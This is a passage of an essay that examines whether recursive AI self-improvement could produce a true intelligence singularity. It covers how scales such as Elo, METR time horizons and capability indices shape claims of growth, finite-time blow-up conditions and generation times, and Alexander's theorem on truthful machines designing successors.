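The philosopher David Thorstad later gave the thesis more of the attention that Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that the idea of an intelligence explosion rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers fails to overcome the case for scepticism. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. But Thompson and colleagues found in 2022 that exponential improvements in hardware had led to only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and underground oil reservoir modelling.

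Even taken at face value, these findings don't imply a ceiling. If a score rises by one point each time the hardware doubles, it passes every finite level as long as the doubling continues. The findings do suggest that progress requires more and more hardware. But "linear", "33 million times more intelligent" and "bounded" all depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

### Is the ceiling in the machines or in the scale?

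Suppose we replace each score x of the counting-number machines, which score 1, 2, 3 and so on, with x/(1 + x). The new scores are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. The machines are the same, and each still scores higher than its builder, but none of them reaches 1.

Changing how we score the machines can also remove a ceiling. In the earlier chain that scored 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, the distance to 200 halves at every step. If we instead score each machine by how many times that distance has halved, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with no ceiling. So if all we know is that each machine is smarter than the last, we can't tell whether the chain is bounded. We also need a reason to prefer one set of scores.

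Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose each machine is 10% more intelligent than its builder, with scores of 100, 110 and 121. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are about 2, 2.041 and 2.083, so the gains on the new scale are about 2.07% and 2.03%, and they keep shrinking. The proportionality thesis fails on this scale, although the machines are the same. Chalmers therefore considers only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence reasonably well. Intuition may be enough to recognize a machine far beyond human level, but it is a much poorer guide to whether machines a billion steps later are still gaining as much as before.

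A ranking does settle whether some possible machine is smarter than every machine in the chain. Suppose the scores in Chalmers's halving chain approach 121.37, and some other possible machine scores 130. Any rescaling that keeps the ranking and gives every machine a finite score will leave the whole chain below that other machine, so the ceiling doesn't depend on the choice of scale. If no possible machine scores 121.37 or more, the ceiling might be only a product of the scale.

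### Three ways to score the same chess players

People use the formula x/(1 + x) to turn odds into chances. If a player's odds of winning are 3 to 1, the player's chance of winning is 3/4.

Ord uses Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength in chess, to show how much the choice of scale can matter. The ratings are based on a model in which each player has a certain strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of this strength, with constants chosen to match an older rating system. Under the usual constants, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

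Suppose a series of chess machines all play against the same opponent, and each is 400 points stronger than the last. Ignoring draws, their results look like this:

| Elo lead over the opponent | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

All three columns describe the same games. Each machine gains the same number of Elo points over the last and has ten times the odds of winning, but its share of games won rises by much less each time and never passes 100%.

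Ord says that this causes confusion when researchers claim that chess machines are improving only linearly. The machines are improving roughly linearly in Elo, but one could equally say that their odds of beating a fixed opponent are growing exponentially. This weakens the evidence from chess and Go against the proportionality thesis, at least where researchers measured the gains in Elo. If exponential growth in hardware leads to linear growth in Elo, then each tenfold improvement in the odds requires multiplying the hardware by a fixed factor. If that factor is less than ten, the odds grow faster than the hardware. It also makes no sense to call a player rated 3,000 twice as good as one rated 1,500, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged.

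The point about Elo doesn't rebut the evidence from weather forecasts, protein folding or oil reservoirs, where researchers use other units. One would have to check in each case whether those units are any more natural than the alternatives.

### Measures that go to infinity together

Ord calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Odds and Elo ratings are similar because Elo rises with the logarithm of the odds, and the logarithm of a number that grows without bound also grows without bound, only much more slowly. So people who disagree about whether progress is linear or exponential can still agree about whether it is bounded, as long as their measures are similar. The share of games won isn't similar to either, because it stays below 100% while they grow without bound.

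A measure can even become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures, which is how long a system runs on average before it makes a mistake. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every 10 tasks, and its successors make one in every 100 and then one in every 1,000. The mean time between failures, counted in tasks, rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000, while the share of tasks without a mistake rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%. If a later machine makes no mistakes, its mean time between failures is infinite, and the share of its tasks without a mistake is 100%.

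Ord points out that a perfectly reliable machine is not paradoxical, though most machines never become one. If we ignore broken hardware, a correct program for adding two-digit numbers already has an infinite mean time between failures, and nobody would call it infinitely intelligent.

Ord compares this with a case in physics. In 1916, Karl Schwarzschild published a mathematical description of a black hole that had a singularity at its outer boundary, the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this singularity came only from the coordinates he had used. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remained when they changed coordinates. Similarly, a machine's infinite score may come only from the scale used. One way to check is to measure the same ability in another reasonable way and see whether the result is still infinite.

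### What an infinite time horizon would mean

This issue affects the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

Ord says the time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. If a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, its time horizon is about 0.69 times its mean time between fatal mistakes. Under that assumption, an infinite time horizon would mean the model never made a fatal mistake. This would be a huge achievement, but only on the kinds of tasks in METR's collection. The model might still be unable to keep learning, need far more examples than a person does, or lack creativity. Another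 system might also solve much harder problems of the same kind with much less computation.

Multiplying the human time a task takes by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to speed up as it passed through the easier range and slow down afterwards, for reasons unrelated to self-improvement.

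On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The updated collection includes much longer tasks than the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, but they fit the doubling time of about four months from the original chart.

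The update also shows how unevenly abilities can grow. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR added tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If this uneven progress continued, the time horizon on tasks a computer can check might keep doubling for years while performance on other tasks barely improved.

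Success rates in actual work at OpenAI are also much lower than the time horizon suggests. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's coding agents now complete without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the share has risen from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore still fail at most of these tasks, whereas METR's method gives a time horizon of about a week for similar models. The two aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents and may have chosen different ones as the agents improved.

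Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. The difference in level seems well supported. Its long-run implications are less clear, because a measure that starts lower and grows more slowly can still grow without limit.

### Tests with a highest mark

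A test scored in percent has the opposite problem, because scores have to level off even if ability keeps rising. For example, early AI systems solved only a few of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI, so later systems had room to score much higher. But if a system solved 98% of them, any later system could score at most two percentage points higher, even if it were far more capable.

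Any later machine can then gain at most 2 percentage points on this test, so its gain would be a poor measure of how much better it was. Converting the scores into odds of solving a problem wouldn't help, because the odds would rise from 49:1 to infinity for any machine that solved every problem. Two machines could both score 100% even if one needed a month for each problem and the other needed a second, or if only one could solve harder problems that weren't on the test.

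Researchers can get around the ceiling on test scores by adding harder tests and putting them all on one scale. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this rather like Elo ratings, treating AI systems as players and tests as their opponents. According to Epoch, the best systems' score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, puts the rate at 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The index has no maximum score, but if people can no longer write tests that the best systems fail, it will stop tracking progress even if the systems continue to improve.

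### What would make the numbers mean something?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who also contributed to the symposium, objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so centred on people that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This suggests choosing a scale whose numbers are tied to something we would care about even if the scale didn't exist.

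Odds of winning meet this requirement. If a machine's odds are 10 to 1, it wins about ten games for every one it loses. But odds measure skill only at a particular game, and no machine can improve on perfect play in a game like noughts and crosses.

The number of problems solved is a more widely applicable measure of intelligence. If we count all the theorems a machine can prove, not just those on a fixed list, the count has no built-in limit. However, a trivial theorem adds as much to the total as a great one. We could give harder theorems more weight, but then the total would depend on the weights we chose.

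Another possibility is to measure the resources a machine saves. If one machine needs 1,000 hours of computing to design a chip and another needs 500 hours to design an equally good one, calling the second machine twice as efficient has a clear meaning. Ord mentions a related proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet, who thinks intelligence is the ability to learn a wide variety of skills efficiently. On this view, a machine that learns a skill from ten examples is more intelligent than one that needs a million, even if both end up equally good at it.

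OpenAI tried a rough version of this by asking 101 people in its research division what they would give up for three months to keep their most advanced coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their computing. If they are right about the team, 60 people with agents are worth at least as much as 100 without them, which makes each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is only their opinion, but the figure has a clear meaning, unlike a gain of 14 points on an index.

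Measuring resources still leaves a choice of which measure to use. Suppose each new machine designs an equally good chip in half the time the last one took, so the time falls from 1,000 hours to 500, 250, 125 and so on. The time saved on a single chip can never exceed 1,000 hours, so by this measure the chain is bounded. But the number of chips a machine can design in 1,000 hours doubles with each new machine, without limit. Someone who needs only one chip gets nearly all the benefit from the first few machines, while every new machine is worth twice as much as the last to someone who can use as many designs as the machines produce.

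## Could infinitely many improvements happen in a finite time?

Infinitely many improvements could happen in a finite time if each took less time than the last and the times shrank fast enough. The argument that the counting-number chain stays finite on every date depends on each machine taking at least a day to build. Without such a minimum, a chain could run through infinitely many machines in a few years. This is the only way the usual models of recursive self-improvement reach infinity.

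The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in a 1996 web article, *Staring at the Singularity*, which Chalmers quotes. Computing speed had been doubling about every two years. Suppose machines as capable as people take over the research, and each doubling still needs two years of work as they experience it. The first doubling takes two years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never passes 4, so infinitely many doublings happen within four years.

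Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming smarter. He then combines the two: if each machine is twice as fast as its builder and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years.

Almost all of the growth in intelligence comes at the very end. Two minutes before the four years are up, after 20 steps, the best machine is only 6.7 times as intelligent as the first designers. The chain passes 100 times their level at the 49th step, about a fifth of a microsecond before the end.

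The proof by induction still works here, so no single machine is infinitely intelligent. All the machines appear before the four years are up, and none is the last, so the model contains no machine that could be running at the four-year mark.

Progress does not speed up when measured by the machines' own clock. Each doubling takes them two years of work, and they live through infinitely many years within four years of outside time. Hutter asks whether anyone inside a simulated society could notice an explosion if everything in it sped up uniformly. He also thinks that people outside would never witness a true intelligence singularity. They might record what the machines did and study it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind until they could no longer connect what they saw with intelligence.

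### Solomonoff's version

The argument goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, though his equations are less simple than the series of halving times. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that people spend a fixed sum each year on machines that do computer science. As computing gets cheaper, this spending enlarges the research community faster, and a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster. With human researchers alone, the computing a dollar buys would double every four years.

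In these equations, the research community becomes infinite after a finite time, however little people spend. If one year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, the community becomes infinite in about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.

Solomonoff guessed that the process might start about forty years after he wrote, when ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would then lead to infinity in about 11 years. He did not believe this literally, writing that infinities in science usually indicate that the equations are breaking down. He conceded that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 instead. Yudkowsky's article is now labeled "obsolete", and Chalmers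 notes that Yudkowsky's later work doesn't endorse the argument from hardware trends.

### The growth equation

Most recent models replace separate generations with smooth growth. They use the equation

rate of improvement = k × A^p

where A is capability, k is a constant, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 0, capability rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, it grows exponentially, like money at compound interest. If p is above 1, it reaches infinity by a definite date, which is what mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

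The border lies at p = 1 because every doubling then takes the same time. Going from 200 to 400 means gaining twice as much as going from 100 to 200, but the rate of improvement is also twice as high. If p is 2, the rate is four times as high, so the second doubling takes half as long as the first, which gives Yudkowsky's series again. Even if p is only 1.1, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings take only about 15 times as long as the first.

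Suppose that p = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1. The rate of improvement is then A², so a tiny gain dA takes a time of dA/A². Adding up these times from 1 to A gives

t = 1 − 1/A, or A = 1/(1 − t).

Capability is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 1,000 at time 0.999. It passes every finite level before time 1, when the formula divides by zero. For other exponents p above 1, with the same start and the same k, the singularity comes at time 1/(p − 1), which is 10 if p is 1.1 and 100 if p is 1.01. Solomonoff's equations behave like the case p = 2 once the machines greatly outnumber the people.

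In a well-known 1960 forecast, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of curve, a hyperbola, to two thousand years of world population and dated its singularity to Friday, 13 November 2026 (Li, Gao and colleagues, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, 2026). The population's growth rate began to fall within about a decade of the forecast, and the population has stayed finite. The curve's fit to past data did not show that population would continue to follow it.

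### Where the exponent comes from

Nobody has measured p for an intelligence explosion, so modellers usually derive it from the economics of research. Ord starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the rate of technological progress is

δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers get only about 1.74 times as much done. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the example of AI researchers who improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, a discovery nobody can make again.

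With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above 0 keeps technology from growing even exponentially. AI changes this because the researchers are now programs. If A measures how efficiently those programs use computing, then doubling A doubles the number of researchers that the same computers can run. The workforce L is therefore C × A, where C is the amount of computing. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

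rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).

With computing held fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, so this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so a singularity requires research returns, r = λ/β, to be above 1.

For example, take λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so that p = 1.3. Doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, which then does 1.74 times as much research. The next percentage gain is 1.41 times as hard to find, so the percentage growth rate rises by about 23%. If the two exponents were swapped, p would be 0.7 and the percentage growth rate would fall with every doubling.

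In this model, efficiency goes to infinity, and Ord suggests "labour explosion" as a better name. At the singularity, a fixed stock of computers would run an unlimited number of researchers, each about as able as a person. He considers the model a kind of lower bound, since machines could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make today's kind of AI good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance on other tasks may level off, perhaps below human level.

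### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the growth equation, anything that grows faster than every exponential also reaches infinity in a finite time. Economic models have the same property. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, technology becomes infinite in finite time under exactly the conditions that produce lasting acceleration.

Ord shows that the link between the two comes from the choice of formula. Let the rate of improvement be f(A), where f can be any rule that turns a level of capability into a positive rate. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ to infinity takes

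∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

There is a singularity if this total is finite, and none if it is infinite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The rule f(A) = A × log A (using natural logarithms) falls between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Capability eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date. Starting from 10, it is about 520 after one unit of time, about 24 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three. The number of digits grows exponentially, whereas in exponential growth it rises steadily.

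Such a rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, perhaps because researchers learn a little from one another. Ord found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularized the word "singularity", preferred this formula in 2003. Kurzweil thought it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world". Smooth growth of this kind would take some luck, because small changes to the rule produce a different result. If the rule is A to the power 1.001, or A × (log A)², there is a singularity, and a little extra duplication of effort would pull growth back below the range in question. Ord says he would have regarded the whole class as an interesting footnote if he had not also considered how long each round of improvement takes.

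### When each step takes time

Smooth equations assume that every gain speeds up research at once. Real feedback takes time, even in the squeal of a microphone too close to a loudspeaker. In Ord's example, the two are 30 metres apart, so the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, and the volume rises in steps of that length. People often don't notice the steps, so a smooth equation describes the squeal well enough. In AI development, one cycle of feedback can take months or years.

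Suppose the machines in the equation with p = 2 benefit from their progress only at the end of each step. With steps of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × A² to A.

| Time | Smooth growth | Steps of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | – | about 16,000 |

When the smooth curve becomes infinite, the chain with steps has reached 6.1. With steps of 0.01, it would have reached about 30. It then grows extremely fast but never has a singularity, because by any date it has made a finite number of finite gains. Larger gains don't change this. In Ord's example, which adds e to the power A at each step, capability soon exceeds any number anyone could write out in digits, but it is still finite at every step.

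A delay has the same effect even if research doesn't come in separate steps, with many teams working at once and their improvements overlapping. Suppose improvement is smooth, but its rate at any moment depends on how capable the machines were a fixed time earlier. During any period as long as the delay, the rate depends only on levels reached by the start of that period, so it stays finite, and so does capability at the end of the period. Ord states this result, and Li and colleagues, who cite his discussion of the time between rounds, prove a version of it. In their model, with research returns above 1, any fixed delay turns the singularity into doubly exponential growth, the kind that A × log A produces.

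*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a related limit from a different model. It uses a reproduction number, an idea borrowed from epidemiology, to measure how much a small gain in AI helps later research relative to how quickly research gets harder. If the number is 1.5, a small extra gain can grow by at most 50% in each development cycle, even with unlimited computing and staff. Only a shorter cycle can make it grow faster. The result applies to small disturbances to an existing trend, so it doesn't by itself forecast total improvement.

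### What a singularity requires

Development cycles do not have to stay the same length, however. Ord therefore treats the generation time, the time that one turn of the chain takes, as a quantity that can change from step to step. He proves that a chain has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

- All the generation times add up to a finite total.
- All the gains add up to more than any finite level.

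If the times taken by the steps have no finite total, only finitely many steps can happen before any given date, and finitely many finite gains add up to a finite level. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays below a fixed ceiling however many steps there are. If the times have a finite total but the gains do not, infinitely many steps fit into a finite period, and capability passes every level.

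Doing much better on one condition can't make up for narrowly failing the other. Suppose the first generation takes a day, the second half a day, the third a third of a day, and so on. Oresme proved that this series has no finite total. Suppose each step also multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. From a start of 1, capability goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and then to a number with more than 600 digits. The chain still has no singularity, because the times have no finite total.

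Now suppose that the generation times are 1, 1/2^1.01, 1/3^1.01 and so on, in days, and that the gains are 1 point, 1/2 a point, 1/3 of a point and so on. The times add up to about 100.6 days, but the gains have no finite total, so capability becomes infinite on the 101st day. Yet the chain has gained only about 69 points after 50 days and about 516 after 100, and it passes every remaining level in the last 14 hours. The example is also physically absurd, since by day 50 each step would take less time than light needs to cross an atom.

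Ord reports that the roboticist Hans Moravec found much the same threshold around 1999. Suppose that each generation of machines designs the next, and that the hundredth generation works 100 times as fast as the first, the thousandth 1,000 times as fast, and so on. The generation times then shrink too slowly for a singularity. If speed instead rises with the square of the generation number, so that the hundredth generation is 10,000 times as fast, infinitely many generations together take only about 1.64 times as long as the first. The argument therefore doesn't require Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, to continue at its usual exponential pace.

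Generation time is easily confused with doubling time, the figure that reports on AI progress usually give. Suppose a new machine appears every year. The first is twice as capable as its builder, the second 4 times, the third 16 times and the fourth 256 times. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and then six weeks, as in Yudkowsky's series. But only one new machine appears each year, so capability is finite in every year. A doubling time that shrinks towards zero is a sign of growth faster than exponential, but it can't establish a singularity.

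### How short could a generation become?

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero. Inventing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips might take decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. Machines can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. A fixed model that kept redesigning the software around it would probably soon run out of useful changes. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, delays are likewise shortest for software improvements, which require training new models, and longest for chip production, which requires building factories.

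Machines might produce their successors sooner by making training faster. Ord discusses a 2025 paper by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson that considers this possibility. If every generation sped up training enough, infinitely many generations might take only a finite time. Eth and Davidson don't claim that such improvements could go on forever, and Ord expects the time to reach a minimum that no ingenuity can reduce.

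Any minimum time per generation rules out a singularity. In Chalmers's chain, each machine is 10% more intelligent than its builder, and the generation times start at two years and halve with each generation. If no generation could take less than a week, the minimum would first affect the eighth generation.

| Years since the start | Steps completed | Intelligence compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
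| 2 | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 2 | 1.21 times |
| 4 | 8 | about 2.1 times |
| 5 | 60 | about 300 times |
| 10 | 321 | about 19 trillion times |

After four years, when the original chain has passed every finite level, this chain has only about doubled its starting intelligence. A year later it has reached about 300 times its starting intelligence. By then it is growing exponentially, at 10% a week, but it is still finite at every date.

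The minimum time per generation matters a great deal in practice. If a generation could take as little as one second, intelligence would rise about 300-fold every minute once the chain reached that pace. This would not be a singularity, but it would still be alarming. Ord similarly argues that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers.

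Both versions also assume that every machine can gain another 10%. Even if that is always true, the minimum generation time prevents the machines from reaching infinite intelligence in a finite time. Shrinking gains are a separate obstacle that might keep their intelligence bounded.

### The course that Ord expects

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially, at a rate set by human research. As machines take over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential. When the generation time can hardly fall further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, the gains shrink and capability levels off.

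The second exponential phase depends on each generation improving by about the same percentage. If each added the same number of points instead, capability would rise in a straight line once the generation time stopped falling. In both cases, a minimum generation time would end the acceleration even if machines were still far below any ceiling on intelligence. Capability might also level off before designs were perfect, for example because increasingly complicated systems become harder to manage.

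Burtsev's model also allows a burst of self-amplifying progress that ends on its own. As researchers approach the limit of one method, further gains get harder to find, until the reproduction number drops below 1. A new method can raise the limit and start another burst.

Ord's account describes what an explosion would look like if one happened. He told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 podcast interview that he thought recursive self-improvement probably would not cause one.

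### Could anyone see a singularity coming?

A growth rate can keep rising without producing a singularity, though someone with the growth equation in mind might expect one. Suppose the growth rate of some measure of AI capability rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. Ord points out that if this pattern continued, capability would grow roughly as e to the power 0.05t², where t is the number of months. That is faster than any exponential but still finite in every month.

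Measurements over a limited period can't settle the question, because the blow-up condition depends on the rate of improvement at every level of capability up to infinity. Suppose one AI follows the p = 2 equation forever, and another follows it up to a capability of one million and then grows exponentially. Their records are identical for the first 99.9999% of the time to the first one's singularity. Slow growth over the measured range could also give way to much faster growth later.

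If doubling capability more than doubles the rate of improvement over some range, Ord counts that as limited evidence for a singularity. He would also ask whether this effect is getting stronger or weaker, and how far and how fast the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times. But near the border between growth that reaches a singularity and growth that doesn't, tiny differences determine the outcome, and measures of intelligence are far too rough to detect them.

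Chance makes the date of a singularity even harder to predict. Li and colleagues study a version of the growth equation in which improvements arrive at random, more often as capability rises. If research returns are above 1, a singularity is certain in this model, but its date is random. As the date approaches, the forecast doesn't become more precise relative to the time left. If the remaining time is uncertain by half when a year is left on average, it is also uncertain by half when a week is left.

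They also calculate how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. If each improvement raises capability by 10%, p is 1.39 (a value they use only for illustration), and the observer accepts a 5% risk of error, their formula gives roughly 30 improvements. By then, capability has grown about 17-fold, and about two thirds of the time to the singularity has passed in the smooth version of the model. This observer knows the original pace of research and sees each improvement as it arrives, whereas people outside an AI company mostly see finished models.

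When p is uncertain, the average waiting time can be infinite even if the wait is finite for every possible value of p. With k = 1 and a start of 1, the smooth equation reaches infinity at time 10 if p is 1.1, at 100 if p is 1.01 and at 1,000 if p is 1.001. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2, the average waiting time is infinite. Li and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their random model. They do not offer any of their dates as forecasts. They start from the growth model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan and colleagues, 2026). Chan and colleagues also treat infinite progress in a finite time as the point where the model breaks down.

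## Can a program design a successor more intelligent than itself?

Some programs can design successors that do more than they can, but nobody has shown that every program can, and an endless chain of such successors needs a smarter one at every step. Several arguments from logic and information theory that seem to rule out such successors entirely in fact rule out much less.

### Building an equal

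Suppose people can eventually build a machine exactly as intelligent as they are. That machine could do what they did and build another of the same level. The chain could then go on forever without any machine being more intelligent than the last. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), John Storrs Hall therefore separates the question of whether people can build human-level AI from whether anything can improve itself without limit.

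He asks whether there is a level of ability above which a program can keep improving itself indefinitely. He calls this hypothetical ability "universality", by analogy with universal computers, which can run any program given enough time and memory. A program below this level would improve for a while and then get stuck.

Hall tries to exclude speed from the question. A human-level program on hardware a thousand times as fast could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes, and it's hard not to call such a machine more intelligent than a person. But the added speed would not help it reach an idea that the slow version could never reach.

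The evidence against universality in 2007 was that every self-improving program had eventually stopped improving. AM and Eurisko, two programs by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, came closest to the kind of learning that people wanted, but they stalled too. Critics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall adds that chimpanzees learn a great deal but will never build an AI as clever as a chimpanzee. More generally, a system that learns quickly has to start with strong assumptions about what it will find, and these can keep it from learning anything that doesn't fit them.

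In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) gives an optimizing compiler as a simple example of a program that stops improving itself. An optimizing compiler rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, but after a few more rounds it would stop changing because it would still have only the optimizations it started with.

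On the other side, Hall finds the history of science the most convincing evidence that universality is possible. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways, and die, but science as a whole has repeatedly replaced its own basic assumptions and has no visible upper bound on what it can learn. Hall concludes that the scientific community is universal, though an average person working alone may fall just short. If engineers can build one machine as capable as a scientist, they can build a community of them. He therefore expects self-improvement to take off only once there are many machines at the level of research scientists, and more slowly than others have feared.

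The record of past progress is suggestive, but it can't show that progress has no limit. Science has also mostly improved people's knowledge and tools, while their brains have stayed much the same. A chain of machines would have to improve the intelligence that designs each successor.

Hall's conclusion is also awkward for anyone who hopes that universality would lead to ever greater minds, because if people already have this ability, they could in principle understand anything that any machine could, given enough time. Machines would be faster and have more memory, but in Hall's words they would differ "quantitatively and not qualitatively". Whether later machines would count as more intelligent depends on whether speed and memory count as intelligence.

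### Alexander's theorem

Alexander argues that, under idealized conditions, a machine working alone always builds a successor less intelligent than itself. He uses the scale on which an agent's score is the smallest ordinal above those of all the ordinal-naming programs it can recognize. (These are the programs that print only other programs of the same kind.)

The theorem is about agents that are truthful, meaning that everything they know is true. An agent knows a fact if it would eventually list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows. Suppose that a truthful parent builds a truthful child, and that the parent knows both the child's code and the fact that the child is truthful. The proof then has four steps:

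1. Imagine telling the child to spend eternity listing every ordinal-naming program it can recognize. The child is a machine, so some program P prints exactly this list.
2. The parent can write P. It writes a general program that simulates any agent under these instructions, and pastes in the child's code.
3. The parent knows that the child is truthful, so it knows that everything on the list really is an ordinal-naming program. P prints nothing else, so the parent knows that P is an ordinal-naming program too.
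4. The ordinal of P is the smallest one above everything on the list, which is the child's score by definition. The parent recognizes P, so the parent's own score must be higher than the child's.

For example, if the child could recognize programs for 0, 1, 2 and every other finite number but nothing beyond them, it would score omega. The parent could write a program that prints everything the child would list. That program names omega, so the parent would score at least omega plus 1.

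The theorem also covers a machine that rewrites itself, with the old version as the parent and the new version as the child. Leaving the design partly to chance does not avoid the theorem. If the parent knows that the child will be truthful, but not which of ten designs it will have, it must know that all ten designs are truthful, so the theorem applies to each of them.

### Why the chain must end

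If every machine in a chain knows its successor's code and truthfulness, the intelligence scores fall at every step. If the scores are ordinals, the chain must end, because ordinals can't keep falling forever, even from an infinite starting point. On other scales, scores can fall forever, as in the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

A countdown from omega must end because every ordinal below omega is finite. The first step lands on a particular finite number, such as a trillion, and at most a trillion more steps can follow. A countdown from ω · 2 first lands on either a finite number or something like ω + 50. From ω + 50, it takes at most fifty steps to reach omega or a finite number, and any step down from omega lands on a finite number. Larger ordinals allow more of these choices, but mathematicians have proved that every such countdown ends.

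It follows that there is no endless sequence of truthful machines in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Alexander points out that this can be stated without referring to ordinals or intelligence. Even someone who thinks his scale measures nothing of interest has to accept it.

The theorem sets no limit on how many generations the chain can have before it ends. The first step down from omega could land on a number with a million digits, so a chain could have more generations than there are atoms in the universe.

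Alexander compares the result to the Knight–Darwin law in biology. The modern form of the law rules out an endless line of organisms in which each is the only parent of the next. Some plants that seem to fertilize themselves occasionally cross with others, for instance when a storm damages the part that shields their pollen.

### Does the theorem apply to real machines?

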